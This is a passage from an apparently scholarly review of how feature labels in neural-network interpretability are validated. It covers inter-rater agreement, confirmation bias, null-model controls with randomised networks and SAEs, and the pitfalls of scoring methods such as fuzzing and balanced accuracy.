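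The passages in the sample were easy to sort, though. The other nine are about things like share trading and American football, so "circular", "round objects" and "words for shapes" would all have given nearly the same answers. Agreement on such passages doesn't show that people and the model had the same label in mind. People and the model also agreed less about which features were easier to predict. Each feature's score was based on prediction accuracy, and the correlation between scores from people's predictions and from GPT-5-mini's averaged 0.74, ranging from 0.63 to 0.86 for the three annotators.

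Agreement was much lower on a harder question. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), three psychologists and the language model Qwen3-235B-Thinking judged which of 723 candidate features were valid. The psychologists judged the candidates separately, then settled their differences by discussion. They accepted 138 features and the model accepted 286, with 103 on both lists. The paper reports that the model found 75 per cent of the features the psychologists accepted. But the psychologists rejected 64 per cent of the features the model accepted. The counts imply a raw agreement of 0.70, a chance agreement of 0.56 and a kappa of 0.31. The paper concludes that people still need to check the model's choices.

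One likely reason for the difference is that raters agree more easily about concrete things. In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026), people marked six features of rituals in written descriptions. Kappa between people was 0.92 for singing but below 0.40 for two others. Language models agreed with each other much less than people did (average kappa 0.23, compared with 0.57).

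Wang, Xu and Yang (2026), in *Interpretable Discriminative Text Representations via Agreement and Label Disentanglement*, keep a feature only if labellers agree on which texts have it. Their features are written definitions for classifying texts, not units inside a generative model, but the same test could be used on any label. A language model proposes a definition, such as "invokes a statute without giving a personal narrative". Two language models then apply it separately to the same texts, and the method drops the definition if their kappa is below 0.70. Vague definitions such as "is the tone ironic?" tend to fail because the models disagree about borderline cases.

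In an audit with 232 human raters, people agreed more with each other, and with the language models, about these definitions than about concepts from an earlier method in which a single model both wrote and applied the concepts. This supports the idea that screening by language models can select labels that people apply consistently. But in a task about science and technology news, kappa was about 0.36 higher between the two models than between people. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that two language models may share blind spots because their training data overlap, so a high kappa between models may be weak evidence of how well people would agree.

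### Keeping only consistent labels

Zhu, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *LatentExplainer*, apply a similar idea to the latent features of image models, including VAEs and diffusion models. For a VAE, their program runs a latent traversal from −3 to 3 and shows the images to GPT-4o, which can interpret pictures. It asks several times for a one-sentence description of the change, with a setting that lets the answers vary. It then calculates how similar the answers are to each other, using the cosine measure described earlier. For *n* answers $r_1, \dots, r_n$, the certainty score is the average over all pairs:

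$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} \mathrm{sim}(r_i, r_j)$$

If the score is at least 0.2617, the program keeps the answer most similar to the others. Otherwise, it outputs "No clear explanation".

The threshold is fairly lenient. Suppose GPT-4o answers "the smile widens", "the person smiles more" and "the hair gets lighter". The two answers about smiling might have a similarity of 0.8, and their similarities to the answer about hair might be 0.3 and 0.2. The average is 0.43, so the program keeps "the smile widens", even though one of the three answers was about hair.

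Zhu and colleagues chose the threshold that best matched human judgements. Three annotators looked at the images for each dimension, and the dimension counted as interpretable if at least two saw a clear pattern. However, the researchers evaluated the method on the same datasets they used to choose the threshold.

The consistency check usually brought the labels closer to descriptions written by the annotators. For one VAE trained on faces, a measure of shared wording rose from 48.8 to 55.7 out of 100. For the same kind of VAE trained on simple shapes, that measure barely changed, and another measure of shared wording fell from 17.2 to 12.6. Changing the question often had a larger effect. The full method tells GPT-4o that two rows of images "show the same pattern of change despite other variations". Without that hint, the first measure was 32.7 for faces. The hint is useful if there is a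 pattern, but it also encourages GPT-4o to find one even when there is none.

A more basic problem is that these answers all come from the same model. Asking GPT-4o repeatedly can expose guesses that change from one attempt to the next, but not a mistake it makes every time. Zhu and colleagues report that GPT-4o struggles with intricate facial features, positions and orientations, so it could consistently overlook a slight turn of the head and still get a high certainty score. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) has a similar limitation. One of its authors checked the feature labels, and GPT-5.6 Sol then classified the features independently, without seeing the author's ratings. It did this three times, but those runs were not independent of each other.

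### When labellers share a mistake

Labellers can agree because they make the same mistakes, having seen the same examples, learned from the same data or expected the same thing. Kappa cannot distinguish this from agreement on correct labels. Suppose two judges decide whether each feature has a clear label, half the features really do, and each judge misclassifies 20 per cent of them. Kappa is 0.36 if their mistakes are independent and 1 if they make exactly the same mistakes.

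Wang and colleagues show how much depends on independence. If two raters have the same error rate η, below one half, and make their mistakes independently, kappa can be at most (1 − 2η)², so

$$\eta \le \frac{1-\sqrt{\kappa}}{2}.$$

A kappa of 0.70 means that each rater is wrong at most 8 per cent of the time, but only if the raters' errors are independent. An error here means misapplying the definition, so two raters could apply a definition perfectly even if it described the feature badly.

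Low agreement is therefore more informative than high agreement. If competent labellers with the same concepts and evidence cannot agree on which inputs a label fits, the label is probably arbitrary or too vague to use, whereas a label they agree on may still be wrong. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), an annotator found that 92 per cent of the labels checked at least partly described their features' top-activating examples, but the labels did not reliably describe how the features behaved on other inputs. A second annotator reading the same top examples would probably have approved most of the same labels.

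The cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1 shows that this can happen with experts. If Cammarata and his colleagues had asked a hundred more people to sort its images into cats and cars, kappa would probably have been close to 1, but nobody would have been more likely to notice the V shape.

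## Confirmation bias in labelling

Labellers may agree only because they share an expectation. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, notice and weigh evidence in favour of what one already believes. Even careful and honest people show it, and psychologists have studied it in tasks much simpler than labelling a neural network.

### Two psychological experiments

*On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960) reports an experiment in which Wason told 29 young adults that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. To discover the rule, they proposed other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each set fitted. Someone who suspected "even numbers going up by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, hear "yes" both times and announce that rule. But Wason's rule was "any three numbers in increasing order", and trying 1, 2, 3 would have shown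 that the guess was too narrow. Only six people gave the right answer without giving a wrong one first. Thirteen gave one wrong answer, nine gave two or more, and one gave no answer.

Some researchers doubt that these people reasoned badly. *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* suggests alternatives to the confirmation-bias account, and Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987 that testing cases that fit one's guess is often a good strategy. If the guess is broader than the rule, some of those cases will get a "no". The strategy fails in Wason's task because his rule is much broader than most people's guesses, so every case that fits the guess also fits the rule.

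In *Genesis of Popular but Erroneous Psychodiagnostic Observations* (1967), Loren and Jean Chapman studied how people interpret evidence they already have. Some clinical psychologists looked for signs of illness in patients' drawings of a person. Many said that suspicious patients drew unusual eyes, although research gave this little support. The Chapmans showed students drawings, each paired with the symptoms of the person who had supposedly drawn it. They had arranged the pairs so that no type of drawing went with any symptom, but the students reported much the same links as the clinicians. In a 1969 study using inkblots, the Chapmans included some real links, but students tended to miss these and report links that merely sounded plausible.

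Wason's participants could have corrected themselves with better tests. The Chapmans' students already had all the evidence they needed, so more of the same kind would probably not have helped.

### How the bias affects labels

Top-activating examples can show that a label is too narrow, but not that it is too broad. Wason's participants used a strategy that could show that a guess was too broad, but not that it was too narrow. That strategy would therefore be useful to a labeller, who could write new legal passages and check whether they all activate the "legal language" feature.

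Labellers may also stop at the first label that fits, as Cammarata did with the cat-and-car neuron. When they have thousands of features to label, they recheck few of them.

Once labellers have chosen a label, they can easily excuse exceptions. Suppose nine of the ten passages that most strongly activate a feature come from contracts and the tenth is a recipe. The labeller can dismiss the recipe as noise, or decide that its numbered instructions resemble contract clauses. Either could be true. But if the labeller would have accepted any tenth passage on similar grounds, the recipe is not evidence for the label.

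Researchers choose which features to publish. If one feature in a thousand looks meaningful by chance, a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 features will contain about 32 such features, enough to fill an impressive page of examples. Readers who see only that page can't tell how the other features looked.

### Naming factors in factor analysis

Social scientists had the same trouble with factor analysis, which summarises many measurements by a few underlying quantities called factors. Each measurement has a loading on each factor, which shows how strongly the two are related. As with topic models, a person has to name the factors, usually by looking at the measurements with the highest loadings.

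Armstrong (1967), in *Derivation of Theory by Means of Factor Analysis*, tested factor analysis on data whose true factors he knew. He invented an analyst, Tom Swift, who knew nothing about geometry or metals and had to classify 63 metal boxes. Swift took 11 measurements of each box, including its volume, weight and surface area, all of which depended on five quantities: length, width, thickness, density and cost per pound. The analysis gave three factors, which accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation, and Swift named them "compactness", "intensity" and "shortness". After he added more measurements, such as hardness and melting point, he got five factors and named them "impressiveness", "cohesiveness", "intensity", "transference" and "length".

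Armstrong also showed how a conclusion can fit one set of data and fail on others. Volume and surface area are different quantities, but their correlation of 0.969 in these boxes might have led Swift to decide that they measured the same thing. A square slab one centimetre thick can have the same surface area as a ten-centimetre cube but only about a quarter of its volume.

A year later, *On the interpretation of factor analysis* (Armstrong and Soelberg, 1968) presented what looked like a study of 50 employees rating their supervisors on 20 traits. The analysis gave nine factors that accounted for 71 per cent of the variation. Armstrong and Soelberg called one factor "fascism" because it linked being responsible with being neither sensitive nor democratic, and another "docility" because it linked being patient and shallow with not being aggressive. They found it easy to name the factors and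 to recall published studies that supported them.

But the employees were invented, and their ratings were random numbers from a published table. Armstrong and Soelberg had attached the trait names before running the analysis. They then kept every factor that accounted for more variation than a single trait. With 20 traits there are 20 possible factors, and on average each accounts for one trait's worth of variation, so some will almost always pass this test by chance.

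Armstrong and Soelberg gave convincing names to factors drawn from random numbers, which shows that a convincing name requires no real pattern. Because they knew the numbers were random, the exercise doesn't show how often this procedure fools researchers. They also surveyed 46 published studies and found that 30 gave no measure of whether their factors were reliable.

Preacher and MacCallum (2003), in *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, blame Swift's results on poor practice and find six faults in his analysis of the boxes. For example, he required the factors to be uncorrelated, although the way Armstrong generated the boxes made wide ones more likely to be thick. He also ignored every loading below 0.7. Using a reconstruction of the data and better methods, they found four factors: thickness, width, length, and a combination of density and cost per pound. They think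 cost per pound didn't get its own factor because too few measurements reflected it.

Their repaired analysis is clearly better, and it shows that factor analysis could have found sensible factors in these boxes. But they knew what the factors should be, and they chose four factors instead of five partly because the fifth did not make the result easier to interpret. An analyst without that knowledge would have found it harder to tell their solution from Swift's.

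Parallel analysis, one of the methods Preacher and MacCallum recommend, does not depend on the factors' names. The researcher runs the same analysis on random data of the same size and keeps only the factors that account for more variation than those from the random data. They apply it to the boxes. In the made-up employee study, it would probably have eliminated most or all of the nine factors.

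### One neuron with three labels

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that the label that seems to fit a neuron can depend on which texts the labeller reads. BERT is a language model that people use mainly to represent sentences, not to write them. The researchers ran sentences from several collections through it and read those that most strongly activated neuron 221 in its last layer. The strongest examples from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with a date and described an event. Those from novels described people taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a bag or pocket.

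Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences to see how common this was. Some sets contained the strongest examples for a neuron, some contained the strongest examples for a random direction in activation space, and the rest contained sentences picked at random. The annotators knew which collection a set came from, but not whether its sentences had been chosen as the strongest examples or at random.

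| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| A random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random selection | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the study's four collections. A pattern needed to hold for only three of the ten strongest example sentences. In sets with a pattern, it held for 6.8 sentences on average, so a typical label left about three unexplained.

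The annotators did not simply imagine the patterns, since they found far fewer in random sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that BERT represents similar sentences by nearby points, so the sentences furthest out in almost any direction will tend to resemble each other. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, so the furthest Quora sentences in a given direction may share one pattern and the furthest Wikipedia sentences another.

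The study does not rule out that one unnoticed property connects the songs, dates and pockets for neuron 221, as the V shape may connect cats and cars. But random directions produced patterns just as often as neurons did, and there is no particular reason to expect a randomly chosen direction to have a hidden meaning. A labeller who had read only Quora questions could have described them honestly and still been wrong about the neuron.

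### Labels for untrained networks

A null model is a randomised stand-in that lacks the structure researchers are looking for. They put it through the same procedure as the real model, and if it does equally well, the real model's result is not evidence of that structure. Parallel analysis uses random data as a null model, and Bolukbasi and colleagues used random directions for the same purpose.

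Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to whole language models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. Transformers are the type of network behind most current language models. The researchers made several randomised versions of each of a set of Pythia models, which had between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. In one version, they replaced every weight with a random number but kept the average and spread of each layer's weights. In another, they randomised everything except the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input. They also used the models as they were before any training. None of these networks had learned to predict text, apart from whatever the trained embeddings contained.

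They trained SAEs on each version and had a language model label 100 features per SAE. To score a label, the language model read passages with certain tokens marked and judged whether the marked tokens activated the feature. The score is the probability that it ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

The scores for the trained and randomised versions of the largest model overlapped, while the randomised versions of the smallest model scored relatively low. Bricken and colleagues had also found that label scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. The overlap therefore seems to depend on the model, and in these tests it was worse for larger ones.

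Heap and colleagues included a control that removed even more structure. They gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, so "party" had a different vector each time. Labels for this control scored close to chance, so the scoring method could detect labels for pure noise. Nobody had tried to do this with the factors in the made-up employee study.

### True of the data but not learned

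Defenders of these labels can reply that the labels may be correct, because even a randomised network receives real text, which has its own structure. If "party" always enters the network as the same vector, a later layer may contain a direction that is active for "party" even without training. Labelling that direction "the word 'party'" would then be correct.

Heap and colleagues show how this can happen in a simple case. Let *z* be a long list of properties of the input, nearly all of them zero, and let each column of a matrix *D* be the direction that represents one property. The input vector is then *x* = *Dz* plus some noise. A layer that multiplies *x* by a random matrix *W* gives

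$$Wx = (WD)z + W(\text{noise}).$$

Each property now has a new direction, but the list *z* is the same. An SAE may therefore still be able to find a direction for each property after the random layer. Real layers do more than multiply, and in small experiments random networks sometimes seemed to make the data sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving existing sparsity or adding to it matters more in language models.

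They found a difference between trained and random models that the label scores had missed. For each feature, they measured how widely its activity was spread over different tokens:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token *i*. If a feature is active only on "party", *H* is 0. If it is equally active on eight legal words, *H* is 3. In the trained models, *H* rose in later layers, as one would expect if features there depend more on meaning and less on individual words. In the randomised models it tended to stay low. The labels for both may have been accurate, but the random models' features were mostly about single tokens.

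Labels that are true only of the text are good enough for studying headlines, but not for finding out what a model learned. A high score is no evidence that a feature came from training if an untrained network would have scored just as high. Researchers who take it as evidence make the same mistake as the people who tried 8, 10, 12, because their test would have given the same result if they were wrong. Heap and colleagues claim that average label scores don't show that SAEs find anything in trained models beyond what they find in random ones, but they don't claim that SAEs find nothing more.

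### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues used a trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They first tested four SAE designs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four reconstructed about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent.

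Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so for Gemma 2 2B the study compared trained SAEs with three baselines. The "frozen decoder" has fixed random feature directions but learns when to use them. The "frozen encoder" has fixed random weights for determining when each feature is active, but learns the directions and activation thresholds. The "soft-frozen decoder" starts with random directions and can adjust them, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

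On the main scores, trained SAEs appear to have little or no advantage over the baselines. The baselines scored 0.87 for the accuracy of predictions from labels, compared with 0.90 for trained SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, which picks the single feature that best identifies a property of a text, such as positive sentiment. They scored 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing, which tests whether changing features can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language spoken there.

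These figures use the best baseline for each test, and no baseline was best at everything. For one SAE design, BatchTopK, the results were:

| Version | Variance reconstructed | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen decoder is also much less random than its name suggests. Suppose *r* is a feature's random starting direction and *f* is a real feature of the language model at right angles to it, both of length 1. The SAE may then learn the direction

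$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f,$$

which has a cosine of 0.8 with *r*, as the rule requires, and 0.6 with *f*. Two random directions in a space as large as Gemma's typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, ignoring the sign. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen direction has almost no chance of coming within 0.8 of any given real feature. That is true, but a direction can be useful with a cosine of 0.6, and this baseline can also learn freely when to activate each feature.

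The other baselines are fairer tests of randomness, and they did worse. With the frozen encoder, only about 30 per cent of features had labels that scored above 0.7. Across several layers, designs and models, trained SAEs significantly outperformed the baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. The claim that random SAEs match trained ones is therefore too strong, though the gaps are much smaller than one would expect if these tests mainly measured what an SAE had learned.

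The probing result also shows how picking the best case can mislead. Each SAE had 73,728 features, and the test used the one that best fitted a property. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with so many features, some will fit by chance. They also examined the best-scoring features from their partly random SAEs and found some with labels such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". Such a feature would have looked like a discovery in a paper about a trained SAE. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

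### Language models as labellers

A language model labelling features isn't affected by fatigue or by the career incentive to find something striking. However, it is usually given the same kind of top examples as a person, and its instructions can encourage it to find a pattern, as Zhu and colleagues' hint did.

Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, criticise the practice of giving a language model the captions of top-activating images and asking for a summary. They say the labels may reflect the language model's own weaknesses, such as miscounting objects, misjudging where things are and reporting objects that aren't there. The wording of the request can also influence or limit the answer, and the cost restricts how many images the model can examine. An earlier study they cite used only a few dozen images to define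 each concept. Newer models may well miscount and misplace objects less often, but the wording of the request could still influence their answers.

Their alternative uses no language model to write labels. They generated images from 40,000 prompts with Stable Diffusion, a widely used diffusion model, and recorded where in each image every SAE feature was active. Separate vision programs named the objects in each image and marked the area each one covered. A feature received an object's name only if the two areas overlapped enough, according to the formula

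$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{area in both}}{\text{area in either}} > 0.5.$$

Suppose an image is divided into 100 squares and a dog covers 30 of them. If a feature is active on 25 squares, 20 of them on the dog, the overlap is 20/35, or 0.57, and the feature gets the label "dog". If it is active on all 100 squares, the overlap is only 0.30 and the feature doesn't get the label. The rule therefore counts activity away from the dog against the label, whereas a person might notice only that the feature was active on the dog.

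The labels also worked on new material. Tinaz and colleagues used them to predict where objects would appear in the finished images for 5,000 other prompts. The average overlap between prediction and result was about 0.26 even at the first step, when the image was still almost pure noise, and it was higher at later steps.

This method replaces one set of expectations with another, because it can only name a feature after objects that the vision programs recognise. A feature for a V shape might be labelled with a list of cats and cars. Style has no outline for a feature to overlap with, and the researchers chose features for cartoons, beach scenes and paintings partly by looking at the top images themselves. Using the same threshold for every feature does make exceptions harder to excuse.

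The main advantage of machine labellers may be that they make null models practical. Heap and colleagues could label features from many randomised networks because no person had to read the examples.

### Safeguards

Labellers can work blind, without knowing whether a set of examples comes from a real feature or a decoy, but how much this reveals depends on the decoys. In the study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, labellers found patterns in 80 per cent of sets from neurons, 14 per cent of sets of random sentences and 82 per cent of sets from random directions. With only the random sentences for comparison, the researchers could have concluded that the neurons were meaningful. That conclusion did not follow, because labellers found patterns about as often in the sets from random directions.

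Contrast examples help identify labels that are too broad. The most useful ones fit the proposed label, or nearly fit it, but don't activate the feature. For "legal language", a labeller might look for court reports, tenancy advice and parliamentary speeches that don't activate it. A random passage about gardening would fit almost none of the labels under consideration, so a labeller would learn little about which is right from the feature being inactive on it.

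Researchers can also hold back some data. Armstrong and Soelberg recommend splitting the data at random, analysing each part separately and publishing both results. Random ratings would probably have produced a different set of factors in each half. But a random split would not have exposed the problem with neuron 221, because a label based on one half of the Quora questions would also have fitted the other half. Exposing that problem requires text from a different source, so Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing labels on several datasets.

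Writing predictions down before testing a label makes exceptions harder to excuse. Armstrong and Soelberg suggest that researchers state in advance how many factors they expect and which variables will go together, even if they have only an informed hunch. A labeller can also decide beforehand how many wrong predictions would justify rejecting a label. One correct prediction might be luck, but someone guessing by coin toss would get ten out of ten right only once in 1,024 attempts on average.

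Researchers can still test many features carefully and then publish only the best. To avoid that, they can show randomly chosen features, as Heap and colleagues did for each version of their largest model, and report the scores the same procedure produced on a null model.

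## Whether a label predicts when a feature is active

A label implies where a feature will be active in text that the labeller never saw. If the label "legal language" is right, the feature should be active in a tenancy agreement and inactive in a recipe. To test this, researchers give a judge the label and some new text, hide the feature's activity, and ask where the feature is active. The judge is usually a language model, because nobody could do this by hand for thousands of features. The label's prediction score measures how well the judge's answers match the recorded activity.

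### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

In simulation, which Bills and colleagues used for the neurons of GPT-2, the judge predicts how active the feature is at every token. The score is the correlation between the actual activity $a_i$ at each token *i* and the predicted activity $\hat a_i$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(\hat a_i-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i(\hat a_i-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

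The bars show averages. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the predictions have no linear relation to the activity. Suppose a feature's activity on "the party hereby agrees" is 0, 6, 9 and 3, and the judge predicts 0, 2, 10 and 8. The judge has identified "hereby" as the strongest token but overrated "agrees", and the correlation is 0.65.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* proposes tests that take less compute and require only yes-or-no answers. It argues that this loses little information, because an SAE feature is inactive nearly all the time, so most of the variation in its activity is between off and on.

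In detection, the judge receives a whole passage and predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, the judge receives a passage with some tokens marked and predicts whether those tokens are the ones that activate the feature. Heap and colleagues used this kind of test on their randomised networks.

A label can be vaguer about the exact token in detection, and about the context in fuzzing, and still score well. Suppose a feature is active on "party" only in contracts, and its label is "the word 'party'". The label does well on fuzzing as long as the marks in the inactive passages fall on other words, but it fails in detection on any passage about a birthday party. A label that scores much higher on fuzzing than on detection may therefore name the right words but miss the context in which the feature is active.

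### Rare features and false alarms

Researchers often summarise a judge's yes-or-no answers by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of active cases that the judge calls active and the share of inactive cases that it calls inactive.

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac12\left(\frac{\text{active cases called active}}{\text{all active cases}} + \frac{\text{inactive cases called inactive}}{\text{all inactive cases}}\right)$$

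Guessing scores 0.5. Plain accuracy would be useless for a feature that is active on 1 per cent of tokens, because a judge who always said "inactive" would be right 99 per cent of the time.

But balanced accuracy can flatter a label that is much too broad. Suppose a feature is active on 100 of 10,000 tokens, and a judge using the label flags 500 tokens, including 90 of the active ones:

| | Feature active | Feature inactive | Total |
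|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 410 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,490 | 9,500 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Balanced accuracy is ½(90/100 + 9,490/9,900), or about 0.93. But the label's precision, the share of flagged tokens that activate the feature, is only 90/500, or 18 per cent. Its recall, the share of active tokens that the judge flags, is 90 per cent. The 410 false alarms barely lower balanced accuracy because they are a small part of the 9,900 inactive tokens, but they outnumber the correct flags by more than four to one.

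A narrower label might lead the judge to flag 100 tokens, 80 of them correctly. Its precision is 80 per cent, and most people would consider it the better description of the feature, but its balanced accuracy is 0.90, lower than the broad label's. The F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), ranks the two labels more sensibly, at 0.80 for the narrow label and 0.30 for the broad one.

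Precision is misleading if the test contains too few inactive cases. With 100 active and 100 inactive tokens, the broad label would produce 90 correct flags and about four false alarms, so its precision would appear to be 96 per cent. Many tests use mixtures like this to save money. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) scored each label on only 640 tokens. A feature that is active on one token in 10,000 would have about a 6 per cent chance of appearing in a random sample of that size, so the paper took half of its test passages from those where the feature was most active. This is a reasonable way to find active cases, but it makes activity look far more common than it is.

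Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show the effect with six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that responds to pets. The label "animal" has perfect recall because it fits every picture that activates the neuron, and "dog" has perfect precision because every dog activates it, but only "pet" has both.

They then tested 18 measures on neurons from image and language models. They took the best available label for each neuron and added random inputs until it covered roughly twice as many, which should lower any useful score. Balanced accuracy fell noticeably for only 54 per cent of neurons, whereas F1 fell for almost all of them. Correlation also fell for almost all neurons when the researchers sampled inputs evenly, but for only 60 per cent when half of the sample came from the strongest examples. Some scores barely fall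 because the features are rarely active. If a feature is active on one token in a thousand, doubling the number of tokens a perfect label covers halves its precision but lowers balanced accuracy only from 1 to 0.9995.

SAE features are designed to activate rarely, so high balanced accuracy is weak evidence that a label is narrow enough. A test with active and inactive text in natural proportions, or with harder inactive passages, would give better evidence. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, includes inactive passages that activate another feature with a similar direction.

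### Good scores without the label

A judge can sometimes do well on these tests without using the label. In the preprint *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found this in fuzzing results on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE features with their labels and scores. The site had stored 1,001 fuzzing runs for 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 small. In each run, language models judged twenty passages that activated the feature and five that did not.

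Neuronpedia had cut each activating passage to 17 tokens around the point of strongest activity, so that point was the ninth token in 91.3 per cent of cases, and the ninth token was almost always marked. In the inactive passages, the software had marked tokens at random, and these almost never included the ninth. Chen tried the rule "say yes if the ninth token is marked", which had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels.

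The first figure depends heavily on how Chen reconstructed the marks. Neuronpedia did not store which tokens it had marked, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the software's code and had to infer which version the site had used. If the marks in the inactive passages fell at random positions, the rule would score 0.880 and beat the language models in only 523 of the 1,001 runs. Another rule depends less on the reconstruction because it uses only the number of marks. Inactive passages had 3.6 marks on average and active ones 1.9, and this rule scored 0.969.

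The judges also may not have used the shortcut. Chen looked at the cases in which the ninth-token rule gives the wrong answer, 16 for each of three judges. Each judge accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 active passages in which the ninth token was unmarked, and rejected all five inactive passages in which it was marked. This gives no sign that they used the position, though 16 cases are too few to be sure. The judges tended to score higher on features for which counting the marks also worked well, and Chen leaves open whether they used the count.

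Still, a rule with no access to the labels can match the judges' balanced accuracy of 0.838, which undermines the usual reading of such a score as proof that the labels are informative. The judges may have used the labels to reach that score, but the score alone is not enough to show that they did.

Other tests also have shortcuts. OpenAI's data for simulating GPT-2 neurons list each neuron's five most activating passages first. Predicting activity throughout those five and nowhere else gives an average correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions from the labels. A simulation can therefore score fairly well by telling active passages from inactive ones, without identifying which tokens activate the neuron. GPT-4 did not see the order of the passages, so it cannot have used that cue.

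A judge is more likely to learn shortcuts when researchers train it specially for the task. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's passages to predict where features are active, and it scored 0.526 on features it had not seen. The same model trained without labels scored 0.438. Most of the first score therefore came from recognising how Neuronpedia cuts its passages, not from using the labels.

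One control is to shuffle the labels, so that the judge gets a different feature's label. If the score hardly changes, it did not depend on the label. Chen ran this control on new passages of 64 tokens, cut so that the strongest activity could fall anywhere in the passage. The judge was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. Over 49 features, the correlation between its predictions and the actual activity averaged 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, scored 0.194 and 0.019. The best rule that predicted activity at one fixed position in every passage scored 0.015.

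These labels contain information about their features. However, a prediction score depends on the judge as well as the label, since the same labels and passages scored 0.331 with one judge model and 0.194 with the other. Scores from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies used the same judge.

Jev's average score was much higher on Neuronpedia's own passages (0.478) than on the new ones, but the two sets of scores ranked the features similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Chen therefore did not find that shortcuts change which features look best. The two sets of passages also differed in length and in their share of active passages, so the shortcut may not explain the whole drop in the average.

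Leakage is a simpler fault. Chen found that the current version of delphi, EleutherAI's labelling software, tests each feature's label on 50 passages, 10 of which the labeller has already seen. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* avoids this by taking the labeller's examples and the test passages from separate articles. It also has two language models write labels and judge each other's.

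If a label clearly beats both shuffled labels and the best label-free rule on passages the labeller never saw, it helps a judge predict where the feature is active in similar text. Many plausible labels would fail this test. But Heap and colleagues showed with randomised networks that the feature need not be something the model learned, and the label may still be wrong about what the feature does to the model's output.

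### How much the set-up changes the score

Researchers make many small choices when they score a label, such as which texts to use and which examples to draw from them. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these choices matter for SAEs trained on two language models, Pythia 160M and Apertus 8B, by changing one at a time and scoring the same features again.

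Their measure of stability is the intraclass correlation:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between features}}{\text{variance between features} + \text{variance within features}}$$

It is close to 1 if each feature keeps roughly the same score when the set-up changes, and close to 0 if repeated scores for one feature differ as much as scores for different features. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. The researchers consider anything under 0.5 poor. In each cell below, the first value is for Pythia and the second for Apertus:

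| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Random choice of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Model that wrote the label | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

As the row for wording shows, rephrasing a label hardly affects its simulation or detection score, so a labeller can choose the wording that is clearer to readers. Fuzzing scores do change with the wording, which is a reason to distrust them.

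The row for the random choice of examples is the most worrying, because nothing about the feature has changed. A feature's simulation score on one set of examples predicted almost nothing about its score on another. The ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on the next about as much as two random lists would, or even less. Two random lists of ten from 250 features share less than one feature on average. A researcher who publishes the ten best-scoring labels from a single run may therefore be selecting them mostly by chance.

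In some cases, scores are unstable across sources of text because the sources differ in content. A feature for source code, for example, should score differently on Wikipedia and on GitHub. But the scores also disagreed between the Pile and C4, which are both large collections of general text, so differences in content are a less convincing explanation there.

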